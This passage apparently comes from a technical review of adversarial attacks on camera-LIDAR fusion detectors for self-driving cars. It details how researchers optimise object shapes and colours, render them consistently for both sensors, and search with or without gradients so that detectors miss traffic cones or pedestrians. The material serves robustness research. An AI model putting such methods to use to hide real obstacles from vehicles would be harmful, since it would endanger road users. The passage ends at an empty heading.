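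Changing an object's colour in the image is nearly as safe, because colour has little effect on the LIDAR data. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* (2023) describes a test in which two cars of the same model, one black and one white, each drove ahead of a LIDAR on a straight road at night, at distances from 0 to 100 metres. The two cars returned almost the same number of points at every distance. The echoes from the white car were about 10% stronger up to 80 metres, and beyond that the difference almost disappeared.

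Some pigments are exceptions. Most commercial LIDARs use infrared light with a wavelength near 905 nanometres, and a surface that looks black to a camera may be dark or fairly bright at that wavelength. *Synthesis of LiDAR-Detectable True Black Core/Shell Nanomaterial* (2022) reports that carbon black, a common pigment, reflected 5.4% of light at 905 nanometres, while black coatings designed for LIDAR reflected 22% to 28%. Colour can also affect the measured distance. *Non-Repetitive Scanning LiDAR Sensor for Robust 3D Point Cloud Registration* (2024) describes tests on paper targets of six colours, all fixed in the same place, and concludes that surface colour affects the laser measurements.

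Ordinary paint and ink leave the LIDAR points where they are, so only the echo strengths may need adjusting, which matters for detectors that use echo strength as an input. Cui and colleagues hold the LIDAR data fixed whenever they alter only an object's colours. This is a fair approximation for most pigments but a poor one for carbon black.

Camera noise doesn't change the scene, so simulating it doesn't require changing the point cloud. But the LIDAR has its own noise, such as small distance errors and missing returns, which a test should sample separately.

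A tester can therefore apply much of EOT's sampling of light, colour and camera noise to a camera-LIDAR system without changing the point cloud. But *AdvScene* found that most of EOT's benefit came from changes of viewpoint, and changing the viewpoint in the image alone makes it inconsistent with the point cloud.

### Matching points to pixels is not enough

Engineers who train fusion detectors face a milder version of this problem. They enlarge their training data by flipping, rotating and rescaling recorded scenes (data augmentation), and each altered image needs a matching point cloud. The survey *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) listed consistent augmentation across sensors as an open challenge.

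*MSeg3D* (2023) treats random flipping as the only transformation that is simple to apply to both sensors' data at once. A mirror-image street could exist, and if the camera is directly below the LIDAR, flipping both recordings from left to right gives roughly what the sensors would record there. Flipping only the point cloud would put each point's surroundings on the wrong side, as *Voxel Field Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) points out. But flipping is of little use to EOT, because a camera doesn't normally see a printed pattern in mirror image. None of the attacks compared earlier lists flipping among its transformations.

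For other transformations, these methods keep track of which point belongs to which pixel. *DeepFusion* (2022) allows different augmentations for the two sensors, such as rotating the point cloud and flipping the image. To find the image data for a point, the software restores the point's original position and projects it into the image with the original calibration.

This restores the correspondence between points and pixels, but that doesn't guarantee that the sensors are consistent with each other. If the software rotates the point cloud by 30 degrees and leaves the image unchanged, it can still match every point to its own pixel. But the image shows a car straight ahead while the points place it 30 degrees to one side, and no single scene would produce both readings.

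Training can tolerate such contradictions. *AutoAlignV2* pastes extra objects into both the camera image and the LIDAR point cloud, working from far to near, and blends each one with the image behind it. A pasted car is therefore partly transparent in the image but solid in the point cloud. Engineers can judge this method by whether the finished detector works better on real data. But a robustness test draws its conclusions from the altered data, so a contradiction between the sensors can look like a successful attack or hide one.

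### Why LIDAR points can't move freely

Attackers might avoid the whole question by changing the point cloud directly, as they change pixels. Guesmi and Shafique give the usual formula for such digital attacks. Each recorded point $x_i$ becomes

$$x_i' = x_i + \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is a small shift in any direction, and the optimisation penalises large shifts.

A real sensor couldn't produce most of these shifts. A LIDAR's beam directions are fixed, so each point has the form $x_i = r_i\, d_i$, where $d_i$ is the beam's direction and $r_i$ is the measured distance. A change in the scene can alter $r_i$ or remove the return, but it can't alter $d_i$. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) make this objection to earlier attacks on point clouds in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*.

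If a sensor's beams are 0.2 degrees apart and one hits a point 10 metres straight ahead, moving that point 2 centimetres sideways puts it roughly halfway between two beams, where the sensor takes no measurement. Moving it 30 centimetres takes it past eight other beams, each of which already has its own return.

A range image is a grid with one pixel for each beam direction, and each pixel stores the distance to the surface that the beam hit. *LidarAugment* (2022), a method for varying LIDAR training data, works with such grids. When two points end up on the same pixel, it keeps the one nearer to the car, since a solid nearer surface would block the beam. A list of freely movable points has no such rule, so it can contain points from both an object and the wall hidden behind it.

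An attacker can in principle shift a LIDAR point along its beam, because this only requires a surface at a different distance. But neighbouring beams usually hit the same surface, so if the attacker chooses a separate shift for every point, the object may need a bump or a pit every few centimetres. These would also change the object's shading in the camera image.

Beam patterns also vary between sensors. Guesmi and Shafique list one older model with 16 beams over 30 degrees and another with 128 beams over 40 degrees. On average, the beams are about 2 degrees apart in the first and 0.3 degrees apart in the second. A 1-metre object at 10 metres would therefore catch about three scan lines from the first and 18 from the second. *Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists beam pattern, noise that varies with distance, and hidden surfaces as reasons real returns can differ substantially from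 simulated ones.

### The dispute over perturbing each sensor separately

Some researchers have nevertheless tested fusion systems by altering each sensor's data independently. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) allowed pixel values to change by up to $\epsilon$ and each LIDAR point to move by up to $\gamma$ metres along each of the three axes. It used projected gradient descent to search for the most harmful changes within those limits. One version of the attack could alter the entire input, and another could alter only the parts inside the boxes around cars.

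They built early-fusion and late-fusion versions of the same detector and compared them with single-sensor versions. On unaltered data, mean average precision was 0.361 for early fusion, 0.350 for late fusion, 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for the LIDAR alone. The fusion models were also usually more robust when the attack altered one sensor's data. Early fusion was clearly more robust than late fusion against attacks on the whole image, but the two differed little under the other attacks.

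Tu and colleagues objected that such changes are inconsistent across the sensors and so "may not be physically realizable", which would make them no threat in practice. They were citing the first version of the paper, which had a different title. Their own attack places an adversarial object on a car's roof and simulates it for both sensors. In the later version of the paper, Wang, Wu and colleagues remarked that Tu and colleagues had used highly visible attacks. That is a fair point about stealth, but it doesn't answer the objection about consistency between the sensors.

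The objection applies much more strongly to the LIDAR attacks than to the image attacks. Changing only the pixels on a car, and leaving the point cloud alone, is close to what repainting the car would do. Moving the LIDAR points by up to 0.3 metres, a limit Wang, Wu and colleagues used in some of their experiments, has no similar physical equivalent. They describe the attacks inside car boxes as closer to physically realisable ones, but a box only limits where the points may move. The points can still leave the LIDAR beams and disagree with the image.

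Wang, Wu and colleagues' own results partly support their critics. They tried adversarial training, which trains a detector on attacked data to make it more robust. After training on shifts of the whole point cloud, early fusion's precision on unaltered data fell from 0.361 to 0.301. After training on shifts only inside the car boxes, it fell to 0.338. When they attacked the LIDAR points on cars, the original detector was more robust than any version trained on LIDAR attacks. They concluded that the choice of attack matters a great deal, and that unrestricted changes to the whole input are not well motivated for self-driving cars.

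### What separate changes can still establish

Altering one sensor's data at a time can show which sensor a detector depends on. Cui and colleagues tested two detectors on a cone with altered colours and shape, giving them the altered image, the altered point cloud, or both. The table shows the average score for the cone. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Image | Point cloud | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
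|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Altered | Unaltered | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| Unaltered | Altered | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.180 | 0.017 |

The two middle rows each pair an image of one cone with a point cloud of a differently shaped one, so neither could come from a real scene. They still show that the altered point cloud caused most of the damage to BEVFusion, and the altered image most of the damage to DeepInteraction. Someone defending these systems would therefore start with the LIDAR input for BEVFusion and the camera input for DeepInteraction.

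Tu and colleagues investigated a similar question without using contradictory inputs. They always simulate the object for both sensors, but they can block the gradient from one. The optimisation then shapes the object to attack the other sensor, while the blocked sensor's data still change with the object.

Separate changes are also useful for worst-case bounds. Let $B$ contain every pair of changes within the limits $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$, and let $C$ contain only those pairs that a real scene could produce. Since $C$ is part of $B$, the greatest harm within $C$ can't exceed the greatest harm within $B$:

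$$\max_{C} L \le \max_{B} L$$

Here $L$ is the detector's loss. A proof that the detector withstands everything in $B$ would therefore cover all the physical changes in $C$. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because projected gradient descent may miss the worst case. A successful attack on $B$ doesn't prove that the detector is physically vulnerable, since the change it found may lie outside $C$. The experiments by Wang, Wu and colleagues compare designs under one kind of stress, but they don't bound the physical risk from above or below.

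Small limits also exclude most changes of viewpoint. When the square object moves from 10 to 20 metres away, its points move by 10 metres and three quarters of them disappear. A bound of 0.3 metres covers neither change.

In *COMMIT*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by combining consistent changes to the image and point cloud with separate noise in each. They write a transformation as two functions, one for each sensor, that share a single parameter $z$, such as the angle by which the car ahead turns. These functions have no formula, so they use the CARLA simulator to produce the image and point cloud at many closely spaced angles. They then run the detector many times, adding random noise independently to the image and the point cloud, and take the median confidence as its output.

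What remains is to cover the angles between the sampled ones. Let $M_x$ and $M_p$ be the largest distances from any image and any point cloud in the range to the nearest sampled one, and let $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_p$ be the noise levels for the two sensors. The median confidence at every angle is then at least the lowest value, across the sampled angles, of the percentile

$$q = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{M_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{M_p^2}{\sigma_p^2}}\right)$$

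where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, the square root is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.31. The guarantee is then the 31st percentile of the noisy results instead of the median. Finer steps between angles make $M_x$ and $M_p$ smaller and bring the guarantee closer to the median.

The noisy inputs are inconsistent because the noise in the image is unrelated to the noise in the point cloud. The bound still holds, because it covers every change of the given size, including the consistent ones. In tests on 62 simulated scenes, Huang, Chu and colleagues guaranteed at least 80% confidence in detecting the car ahead in every scene, over a range of rotations. They guaranteed a reasonably accurate box (an overlap score of at least 0.5) in 33 of the 62. The method assumes that readings change in a regular way over very small steps, which they checked by experiment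 but didn't prove. The guarantees also apply only to the two sensors as simulated.

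## Moving the object in 3D and rendering it for both sensors

A tester can avoid contradictions between the sensors by changing a 3D model of the object instead of the recordings. For each random draw, software moves the model and computes what the camera and the LIDAR would record. Both readings come from the same object in the same place, so they are consistent with each other as far as the two simulations are accurate. The rest of EOT stays the same, including averaging the loss over many draws.

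### The objective for two sensors

Cao and colleagues set out this approach in 2021. They start from the mesh $S$ of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and search for an altered mesh $S^a$ that the detectors miss:

$$\min_{S^a}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}_a(t(S^a)) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_r(S^a, S)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(S^a, S) \le \epsilon$$

Each transformation $t$ turns the mesh about its vertical axis and shifts it across the ground. The software then renders the moved mesh twice:

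$$PC^a = R_l\big(t(S^a),\, PC\big), \qquad IMG^a = R_c\big(t(S^a),\, IMG,\, C\big)$$

$PC$ and $IMG$ are a point cloud and an image that a real car recorded together. The LIDAR renderer $R_l$ inserts the object into $PC$, and the camera renderer $R_c$ inserts it into $IMG$. The mesh is in the LIDAR's coordinates, and the calibration matrix $C$ converts these to the camera's. The two readings match because both renderers use the same moved mesh, $t(S^a)$.

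The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_a$ measures how confidently the system detects the object. The systems in these tests use late fusion with hand-written merging rules, which gradients can't pass through, so Cao and colleagues minimise the sum of the camera and LIDAR detectors' confidences. A merging rule can't restore an object that neither detector detects.

The second loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$, keeps the surface smooth by penalising mesh corners that move differently from their neighbours. It also keeps the object's base at road level. The limit $\epsilon$ was usually 2 centimetres along each axis, and the optimisation used nearly all of it. In one test on traffic cones, corners moved an average total of 5.92 centimetres across the three axes, out of a possible 6.

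The optimisation varied the object's distance from 5 to 35 metres, its sideways position by up to 0.3 metres and its angle by up to 5 degrees either way. By contrast, Athalye and colleagues sampled every angle but only a narrow range of distances for their printed objects. The newer ranges suit a car approaching an object in its own lane, but the object may not work against a car arriving from a side road.

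### One point, two readings

The calculation is easy to follow for a single point. As in the earlier example, the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and sits 0.5 metres directly below the LIDAR. Take a point on the object that is straight ahead and 1 metre below the LIDAR, which makes it 0.5 metres below the camera. At a distance $Z$ ahead, its LIDAR range $r$, its elevation $\theta$ and its position $v$ below the centre of the picture are

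$$r = \sqrt{Z^2 + 1^2}, \qquad \theta = -\arctan\frac{1}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{1000 \times 0.5}{Z}$$

Moving the object from 10 to 12 metres ahead changes all three:

| | 10 m ahead | 12 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| LIDAR range | 10.05 m | 12.04 m |
| LIDAR elevation | −5.7° | −4.8° |
| Pixels below centre | 50 | 42 |

A tester couldn't get the same result by editing the recorded point. Sliding it along its original beam to a range of 12.04 metres would leave its elevation at −5.7 degrees. The point would then be about 1.2 metres below the LIDAR, which is 20 centimetres too low, and would project 58 pixels below the image centre instead of 42.

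The elevation changes by almost a degree, which is more than two beam spacings if the beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically. Different beams now hit that part of the object, and probably none of them hits exactly the same point. The LIDAR renderer therefore casts all the beams again and records where they hit the object in its new position, rather than tracking individual points.

This method moves the object but leaves the recorded road and buildings where they are. Each pair of readings could still come from a real scene in which someone moved the object while the car stood still. But a car driving towards the object wouldn't record a series of such pairs, because the background would change too.

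### Shape or colour

Cao and colleagues alter only the object's shape, because both sensors register shape, while paint would mainly affect the camera. They also argue that an adversarial colour pattern would make the object more conspicuous and harder to reproduce accurately.

The drawback is that one set of changes has to work against two detectors. By the chain rule, the gradient for the position of a mesh corner $q$ is a sum of two terms:

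$$\nabla_q \mathcal{L} = J_l^{\top}\, \nabla_{PC}\, \mathcal{L} + J_c^{\top}\, \nabla_{IMG}\, \mathcal{L}$$

$J_l$ lists how much each LIDAR reading changes when the corner moves, and $J_c$ lists how much each pixel changes. The LIDAR and camera terms can oppose each other. Suppose moving a corner outwards by 1 centimetre lowers the LIDAR detector's confidence by 0.03 but raises the camera detector's by 0.02. The sum falls by only 0.01, a third of the drop for the LIDAR detector alone. If the optimisation could also repaint that part of the object, it could offset the rise in the camera detector's confidence without changing the point cloud.

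Tu and colleagues (2021) therefore criticised an early version of this work for leaving out colour, which they consider crucial for attacking the image. Varying only the shape is reasonable if the goal is to test whether an ordinary-looking object could go undetected. But a detector that withstands shape changes may still fail on a painted object, so a worst-case test should vary both.

### Averaging over recorded frames

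Tu and colleagues optimise the object's shape and colour together. Its mesh has 162 corners and 320 triangles, and each triangle carries a 5 × 5 grid of colours, so the optimisation can adjust 486 numbers for shape and 24,000 for colour. They place the object on the roof of a car in a recorded scene, and locate the roof by fitting a 3D car model to the LIDAR points on that car.

A ray caster simulates the LIDAR by sending out beams with the same spacing as the real sensor's and calculating where each one meets the mesh. The camera image comes from a soft rasteriser, a renderer that blurs the edges of triangles so that gradients can pass through them. A distant light source imitates the sun.

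The software also has to work out which surfaces are hidden behind others. For each LIDAR beam, it compares the simulated distance with the recorded one and keeps the nearer point. An image contains no distances, so a neural network estimates the depth of every pixel from the image and the few pixels where LIDAR provides a measured depth. If a lamp post is 15 metres away and the object is 20 metres away, the rendered image shows the post wherever the two overlap. Because the image relies on estimated depth and the point cloud on measured depth, the visible parts of the object may still differ slightly between them.

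Their main departure from ordinary EOT is in what they average over. Let $D$ be a collection of recorded camera-LIDAR frames, and let $G(x, \mathcal{M})$ be frame $x$ with the mesh $\mathcal{M}$ inserted. In simplified form, the objective is

$$\min_{\mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(G(x, \mathcal{M}))\big]$$

The method uses viewpoints from recorded frames rather than invented ones. Each vehicle in a frame counts as a separate sample, which gave 12,284 samples from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and 77,818 from the researchers' own larger dataset. A single object has to hide all these vehicles at the distances and angles recorded.

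Using a recording avoids the unrealistic combinations of distance, light and noise that can arise when each is sampled independently. The background also matches the car's position, which it doesn't when software moves an object around within one frame.

The recordings also limit what the test covers. The larger dataset contains only daytime scenes, so averaging over it doesn't show how the object performs under headlights or street lamps. Common views dominate the average unless the tester gives rare ones more weight. The object's position is also fixed relative to the roof, so the average doesn't cover an object that sits slightly crooked. A tester could combine the two methods by randomly shifting and turning the object slightly in every recorded frame.

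The idea of averaging over recordings came from a LIDAR-only attack by some of the same researchers, *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020), which optimised a single shape over all the vehicles in KITTI's training set. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sum as a general formula for such attacks, with the object's position and orientation as a separate input. It proposes a standard framework because few earlier studies had shared their code or set-up, which makes results hard to reproduce.

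### Optimising shape and colour in stages

Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) use a similar pipeline in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, optimising one object over 3,712 KITTI frames and testing it on 3,769 others. They assign one colour to each corner of the mesh and blend the colours across each triangle. The 162 corners have only 486 colour values in total, so the pattern is much smoother than one with 24,000.

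They attack two types of system differently. EPNet merges image and LIDAR features inside one network, so they use gradients from its output to optimise the object's shape and colours together. Frustum PointNet runs a separate image detector before its LIDAR network, so they first optimise the shape against the LIDAR network, using the correct image boxes, and then keep the shape fixed and optimise the colours against the image detector. *Towards Universal Physical Attacks on Cascaded Camera-LiDAR 3D Object Detection Models* (Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) had already used this two-stage method.

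Optimising the shape first and then the colours is simpler than optimising them together, but the second stage can't revise the shape. If that shape makes the car easier to detect in the image, only the colours can compensate.

Abdelfattah and colleagues also measure the effect of each sensor differently for the two systems. For Frustum PointNet, they insert the object into only the image or only the point cloud, so the image and point cloud no longer show the same scene. For EPNet, they insert it into both but restrict what the optimisation can change. The LIDAR-only attack changes the shape of a plain grey object, and the image-only attack paints a sphere of fixed shape. The EPNet comparison is more realistic because each version of the object could exist.

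### Beams that hit or miss

Ray casting gives an exact gradient for a beam that already hits the object. Suppose a beam pointing straight ahead hits a triangle that faces the sensor, at a spot where the three corners have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If their distances ahead are $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the measured distance is

$$r = 0.5\,z_1 + 0.3\,z_2 + 0.2\,z_3$$

Pushing the first corner back by 1 centimetre lengthens the measured distance by half a centimetre. The optimisation can therefore calculate how each corner affects each return, much as the matrix $M$ links texture pixels to picture pixels.

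The difficulty arises at the object's edge. If the edge moves sideways past a beam, the measured distance may jump from 10 metres to 30 metres, the distance to the wall. Just before the jump, moving the edge doesn't change the measured distance, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate that a jump is near.

Averaging over random positions doesn't solve this. Suppose a strip 10 centimetres wide stands 10 metres away, where the beams are 3.5 centimetres apart. Over many random sideways positions, it gets $10/3.5 = 2.86$ hits per scan line on average. Widening it to 11 centimetres raises the average to 3.14, so each extra centimetre adds about 0.29 hits. But in almost every draw, a tiny change in width doesn't change the number of hits, so the gradient of the count is zero. The average of these gradients is also zero, even though the average count depends on the width. EOT normally relies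 on the gradient of an average being equal to the average of the gradients, and this rule fails when the loss jumps.

A gradient attack that uses plain ray casting therefore has gradients for moving a surface nearer or further away, but not for making the object slimmer so that fewer beams hit it. The attack may miss stronger adversarial shapes, so a tester may overestimate the detector's robustness.

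Soft rasterisation removes this problem for the camera. Each triangle has an influence close to 1 on pixels well inside it and about 0.5 on pixels at its edge, fading smoothly outside. When an edge moves, nearby pixels change gradually, which provides a gradient. Tu and colleagues note that even hidden parts of the mesh can then receive gradients. The smoothing also slightly blurs the image.

Newer LIDAR simulators can do something similar. *LiDAR-RT* (2024) represents a driving scene as many soft-edged blobs, called Gaussians, and combines their contributions along each beam. A beam near the edge of a blob picks up only part of its contribution, so small movements can change the reading gradually. To compute the gradients, the program casts the same beams a second time, because storing the order in which every beam met the blobs would take too much memory. *LiDAR-RT* was designed to simulate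 LIDAR recordings of moving scenes, but an attack on a detector could use the same kind of gradient.

### Soft membership of grid cells

A second break in the gradient occurs inside many LIDAR detectors. Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo, which Cao and colleagues attacked, sorts points into a grid of cells and computes features such as the number of points in each cell. A cell's count stays constant as points move within it and jumps by one when a point enters or leaves, so the gradient of the count is zero everywhere except at the cell's boundary, where it doesn't exist.

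Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, solved this by letting a point belong partly to several cells. For a cell of length $L$, width $W$ and height $H$ with its centre at $(x_c, y_c, z_c)$, the membership of a point $(x, y, z)$ is

$$m = \left(1 - \frac{|x - x_c|}{L}\right)\left(1 - \frac{|y - y_c|}{W}\right)\left(1 - \frac{|z - z_c|}{H}\right)$$

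The formula applies to the eight cells whose centres surround the point. In the example that Cao and colleagues give in their 2021 paper, each cell is 1 unit long, wide and high, and the point is at $(0.8, 0.7, 0.1)$. The centre of the cell that contains it is $(1, 1, 0)$, so its membership there is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$$

The other seven cells share the remaining 0.496. Moving the point to $x = 0.81$ raises its membership in its own cell to 0.510, so there is now a gradient to follow.

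But the real detector counts this point as 1, not 0.504. In 2019, Cao and colleagues found that such errors changed the network's output, so that an object optimised with soft counts might not work against the real system. They therefore replaced the straight-line distance with a steep curve. In the 2021 version, for a cell of length 1, each distance such as $|x - x_c|$ becomes

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\big(\mu\,(|x - x_c| - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

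With $\mu = 100$, this is nearly 0 inside the cell and nearly 1 outside it. The example point's membership rises from 0.504 to about 1.

The steeper curve brings back some of the original problem, because it's nearly flat except close to a boundary. With $\mu = 100$, the slope falls below 1% of its peak about 0.03 units from the boundary. If points are spread evenly through a unit cell, about one in six is close enough to some side to provide a useful gradient. With $\mu = 1000$, it's about one in 55. Lowering $\mu$ to 10 raises the share to more than nine in ten but makes the counts less accurate.

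Cao and colleagues' tests fit this trade-off. The attack succeeded in all 20 driving scenes with $\mu = 100$, but in 75% with $\mu = 10$ and 60% with $\mu = 1000$. A failed attack may reflect a poorly chosen approximation rather than a robust detector, so testers should try several values of $\mu$.

The method computes the other cell features from the memberships. The soft count is the sum of the memberships, and the mean height is the average height of the points, weighted by membership. Whether a cell is empty is still a binary value, so the method uses the exact value to compute the loss but substitutes the gradient of the soft count when it backpropagates. The straight-through estimator for printed images works the same way.

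In 2020, Tu and colleagues attacked a modified detector that takes soft densities as input, instead of approximating the original, whose input records only whether each cell is occupied. The gradients are exact for the modified detector, but not for the original, which they attacked using a gradient-free search.

### Searching without gradients

Jumps at edges or cell boundaries don't affect a search that only compares scores. Tu and colleagues' 2020 paper used a genetic algorithm with a population of 16 meshes. Each round, the algorithm keeps the best mesh and replaces the rest with new ones that mix the coordinates of two earlier meshes, sometimes with random noise. Each mesh's score is an average over 100 detector runs, so this is a form of EOT without gradients.

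Two of the papers seem to disagree about how well genetic search works. Tu and colleagues found that it did about as well as gradients against the density-based detector, while Cao and colleagues (2021) found that it did far worse. Their gradient method lowered the loss as much in 133 steps as a genetic search did with 2,000 candidate shapes, about 15 times as many.

The size of the search probably explains much of the difference. In the 2020 experiments, one round of 16 meshes took about 1,600 detector runs. The algorithm reduced its random changes only after 100 rounds without improvement, or about 160,000 runs. The two results suggest that a search without gradients can find strong shapes if it runs long enough, and that a short search that fails is poor evidence that the detector is robust.

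For black-box attacks, Cheng and colleagues compute the gradient on a substitute detector that they have full access to. They then check whether the proposed step also lowers the loss on the target, which requires only the target's scores. If the loss doesn't fall, they leave the mesh unchanged.

In *Agent-OBJ* (2026), Li and colleagues change a text description of a pedestrian instead of using gradients or random changes to a mesh. A language model adds, removes or replaces one phrase at a time in the description of either the figure's shape or its appearance, choosing from about 30 phrases of each kind. An image generator turns the text into pictures of the figure from four sides, and other software uses them to build a 3D object made of Gaussians, like the scenes in *LiDAR-RT*.

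The software inserts this object into a recorded street scene from nuScenes, another public driving dataset, using the recording car's calibration. It renders the camera image and casts simulated LIDAR beams, adding distance noise that grows slightly with range. It then turns the object in place to 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. At each angle it queries an image detector and a camera-LIDAR fusion detector, so each candidate takes eight queries. The detectors return only boxes and confidence scores. The search keeps the new text if the total loss falls and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

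Describing the object in text makes the search much smaller than searching over a mesh directly, because a mesh has hundreds of adjustable numbers. Changing one of those numbers by a centimetre rarely has much effect on its own, whereas changing a phrase can alter the whole figure in one step. But the search can only find objects that the phrases describe and the generator can produce, so a failed search leaves most possible shapes untested.

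Gradients can also guide the choice of words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *OBJVanish*, a LIDAR-only forerunner of *Agent-OBJ* by some of the same researchers. They pass gradients from the detector back through a differentiable renderer to the text. This requires a differentiable detector and access to its internals, neither of which *Agent-OBJ* needs.

### What four angles can miss

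*Agent-OBJ* averages the loss over its four angles and adds a penalty for uneven results. For each detector, the loss at an angle is the amount by which its confidence exceeds the detection threshold, or zero if the detector misses the object. The search minimises

$$\text{mean loss} + 0.1 \times \text{standard deviation across angles}$$

plus a term that keeps the figure looking like a pedestrian.

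Penalizing uneven losses across angles can make the search keep an object that is detected more often. Suppose, for a single detector, that one object has losses of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 at the four angles, and another has 0.1 at all of them. Both average 0.1, but with the penalty the first scores 0.117 and the second 0.100, so the search keeps the second. The detector misses the first object at three angles and finds the second at all four. In practice the penalty seems to have helped, since removing it cut the rate at which both detectors missed the object by more than half.

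The number of angles is a more serious limitation. Li and colleagues optimise and test each object at the same four angles, so the results don't show what happens at angles in between, such as 45 degrees. The generator also drew the figure from these four angles, and the 3D object may well be least accurate between them, where the software had no picture to work from.

Testing on the angles used in the search also lets objects pass by luck. If the four angles were independent random samples, an object that fools the detectors at half of all angles would fool them at all four one time in 16. A search through 100 such objects would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one that passes. With 40 angles, the number of poses Athalye and colleagues used in each batch, a single object would pass by luck about once in a trillion tries. Real searches are less extreme, because each candidate resembles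 the one before it and nearby angles give similar results, but the error always makes the attack look better than it is.

Rotating the object also doesn't account for distance. In simulations for *OBJVanish*, the objects' success varied greatly with distance but much less with viewing angle or the car's speed. *Agent-OBJ* places its objects between 5 and 15 metres away, but it optimises a new object for each recorded moment and keeps that object at one distance. Its results therefore don't show whether the same object would stay undetected as a car approached.

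Cao and colleagues' 2021 test is stronger on this point. They placed each finished cone at 20 new random positions in each of three distance bands between 5 and 35 metres. The average success rate was about 96% with EOT and about 80% without it. However, the test covered almost no change in angle, which the other paper covered better.

### What each method costs

The papers report their computing effort in different units, which makes only a rough comparison possible.

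| Method | What it averages over | Reported or implied effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | Random positions in one recorded scene | About 1,000 candidate shapes per scene |
| Tu and colleagues, 2020, genetic search | Recorded vehicles | About 1,600 detector runs per round |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2021 | 3,712 recorded frames | 3,712 frames to render per pass through the data |
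| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Four angles in one recorded scene | 800 detector runs per scene |

When the attack uses gradients, every extra view requires two more renderings, one for each sensor, and backpropagation through the detectors and both renderers. Tu and colleagues (2021) found that creating a new object at every step of adversarial training was too slow, so they kept updating the same one. An object optimised over a whole dataset takes longer to produce than one optimised for a single scene, but it needs no further optimisation for a new scene.

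*Agent-OBJ* needs comparatively few detector runs, but it also has to generate the objects. Its test used 50 recorded moments with about 100 candidates each, for a total of about 5,000 generated objects and 40,000 detector runs. Li and colleagues report that generating the objects takes most of the computation outside the detector runs. They reduce this somewhat by reusing the figure's geometry when only the description of its appearance changes.

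More angles would therefore add little computation to the most demanding step, because the software can turn an existing object without generating a new one. Using 40 angles throughout the search would still raise the number of detector runs from 800 to 8,000 per scene. Testing only the finished object at 40 new angles would take 80 runs, a tenth of the original number, and would show whether the object works between the four angles used to create it.

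## Timing, calibration and materials that the simulation leaves out

Rendering one 3D object for both sensors keeps their readings consistent inside the simulation. On a real car the readings never match exactly, because the sensors record at slightly different times and engineers know the sensors' positions only approximately. Real laser beams also behave less regularly than simulated ones. An object optimised without these errors may fail outside the simulation, so a tester needs to know how large they are and which ones to sample.

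### A sweep and a snapshot

A rotating LIDAR scans in one direction after another. At 10 turns per second, a full turn takes 0.1 seconds, while a camera captures its picture almost at once. If the camera takes its picture half a turn before the beam reaches an object, the two readings are 0.05 seconds apart. An object moving sideways at 5 metres per second relative to the car travels 0.25 metres in that time. At a distance of 10 metres and with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this amounts to

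$$\Delta u = \frac{f v \tau}{Z} = \frac{1000 \times 5 \times 0.05}{10} = 25 \text{ pixels}$$

where $v$ is the sideways speed and $\tau$ the time offset. An object 1 metre wide covers 100 pixels at that distance, so about a quarter of its LIDAR points land on the background beside it.

Driving straight towards an object disturbs the match less. A car moving at 15 metres per second covers 0.75 metres in 0.05 seconds. In that time, a point 1 metre to the side moves from 100 to 108 pixels off-centre, but its distance changes by 0.75 metres. Software can correct for the car's own movement, which the car measures. Correcting for the movement of other road users is harder, because the software first has to estimate it.

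The sweep barely distorts the object, because the beam crosses a 1-metre object 10 metres away in about 1.6 milliseconds, during which the object moves 8 millimetres. The main error is the offset between the point cloud and the camera image.

Tu and colleagues point out that the calibration goes out of date for LIDAR points recorded before or after the picture. An error of a few pixels can matter a great deal, because things far apart in the world may be neighbours in the picture. If a signpost 10 metres away stands in front of a building 40 metres away, a small shift can link a LIDAR point on the building to a pixel on the signpost. Tu and colleagues suggest that such wrong links help cause false detections far from an adversarial object. They also attribute these detections to the network mixing information from neighbouring pixels, but they don't measure how much each cause contributes.

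Their renderer and the one used by Cao and colleagues place the object in a single position for both sensors. The object therefore has no timing error, although moving things in the recorded street around it do. To include timing, a tester can give the object a velocity $v$ and render it where it would be when each beam fires:

$$p(\varphi) = p_0 + v\left(t_0 + \frac{\varphi}{360^\circ}\,T - t_{cam}\right)$$

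Here $p_0$ is the object's position when the camera takes its picture at time $t_{cam}$. The LIDAR starts a rotation at $t_0$, completes it in $T$ seconds and reaches the object at angle $\varphi$. The times come from the recording's timestamps, so the tester only has to sample the velocity. If the times were random, the object's timing would not match that of the recorded background.

This formula applies only to rotating sensors. Guesmi and Shafique also list flash LIDARs, which light up a wide area with each pulse, and MEMS LIDARs, which steer the beam with a tiny mirror. Each type needs its own timing model.

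### What a delayed sensor does to detection and tracking

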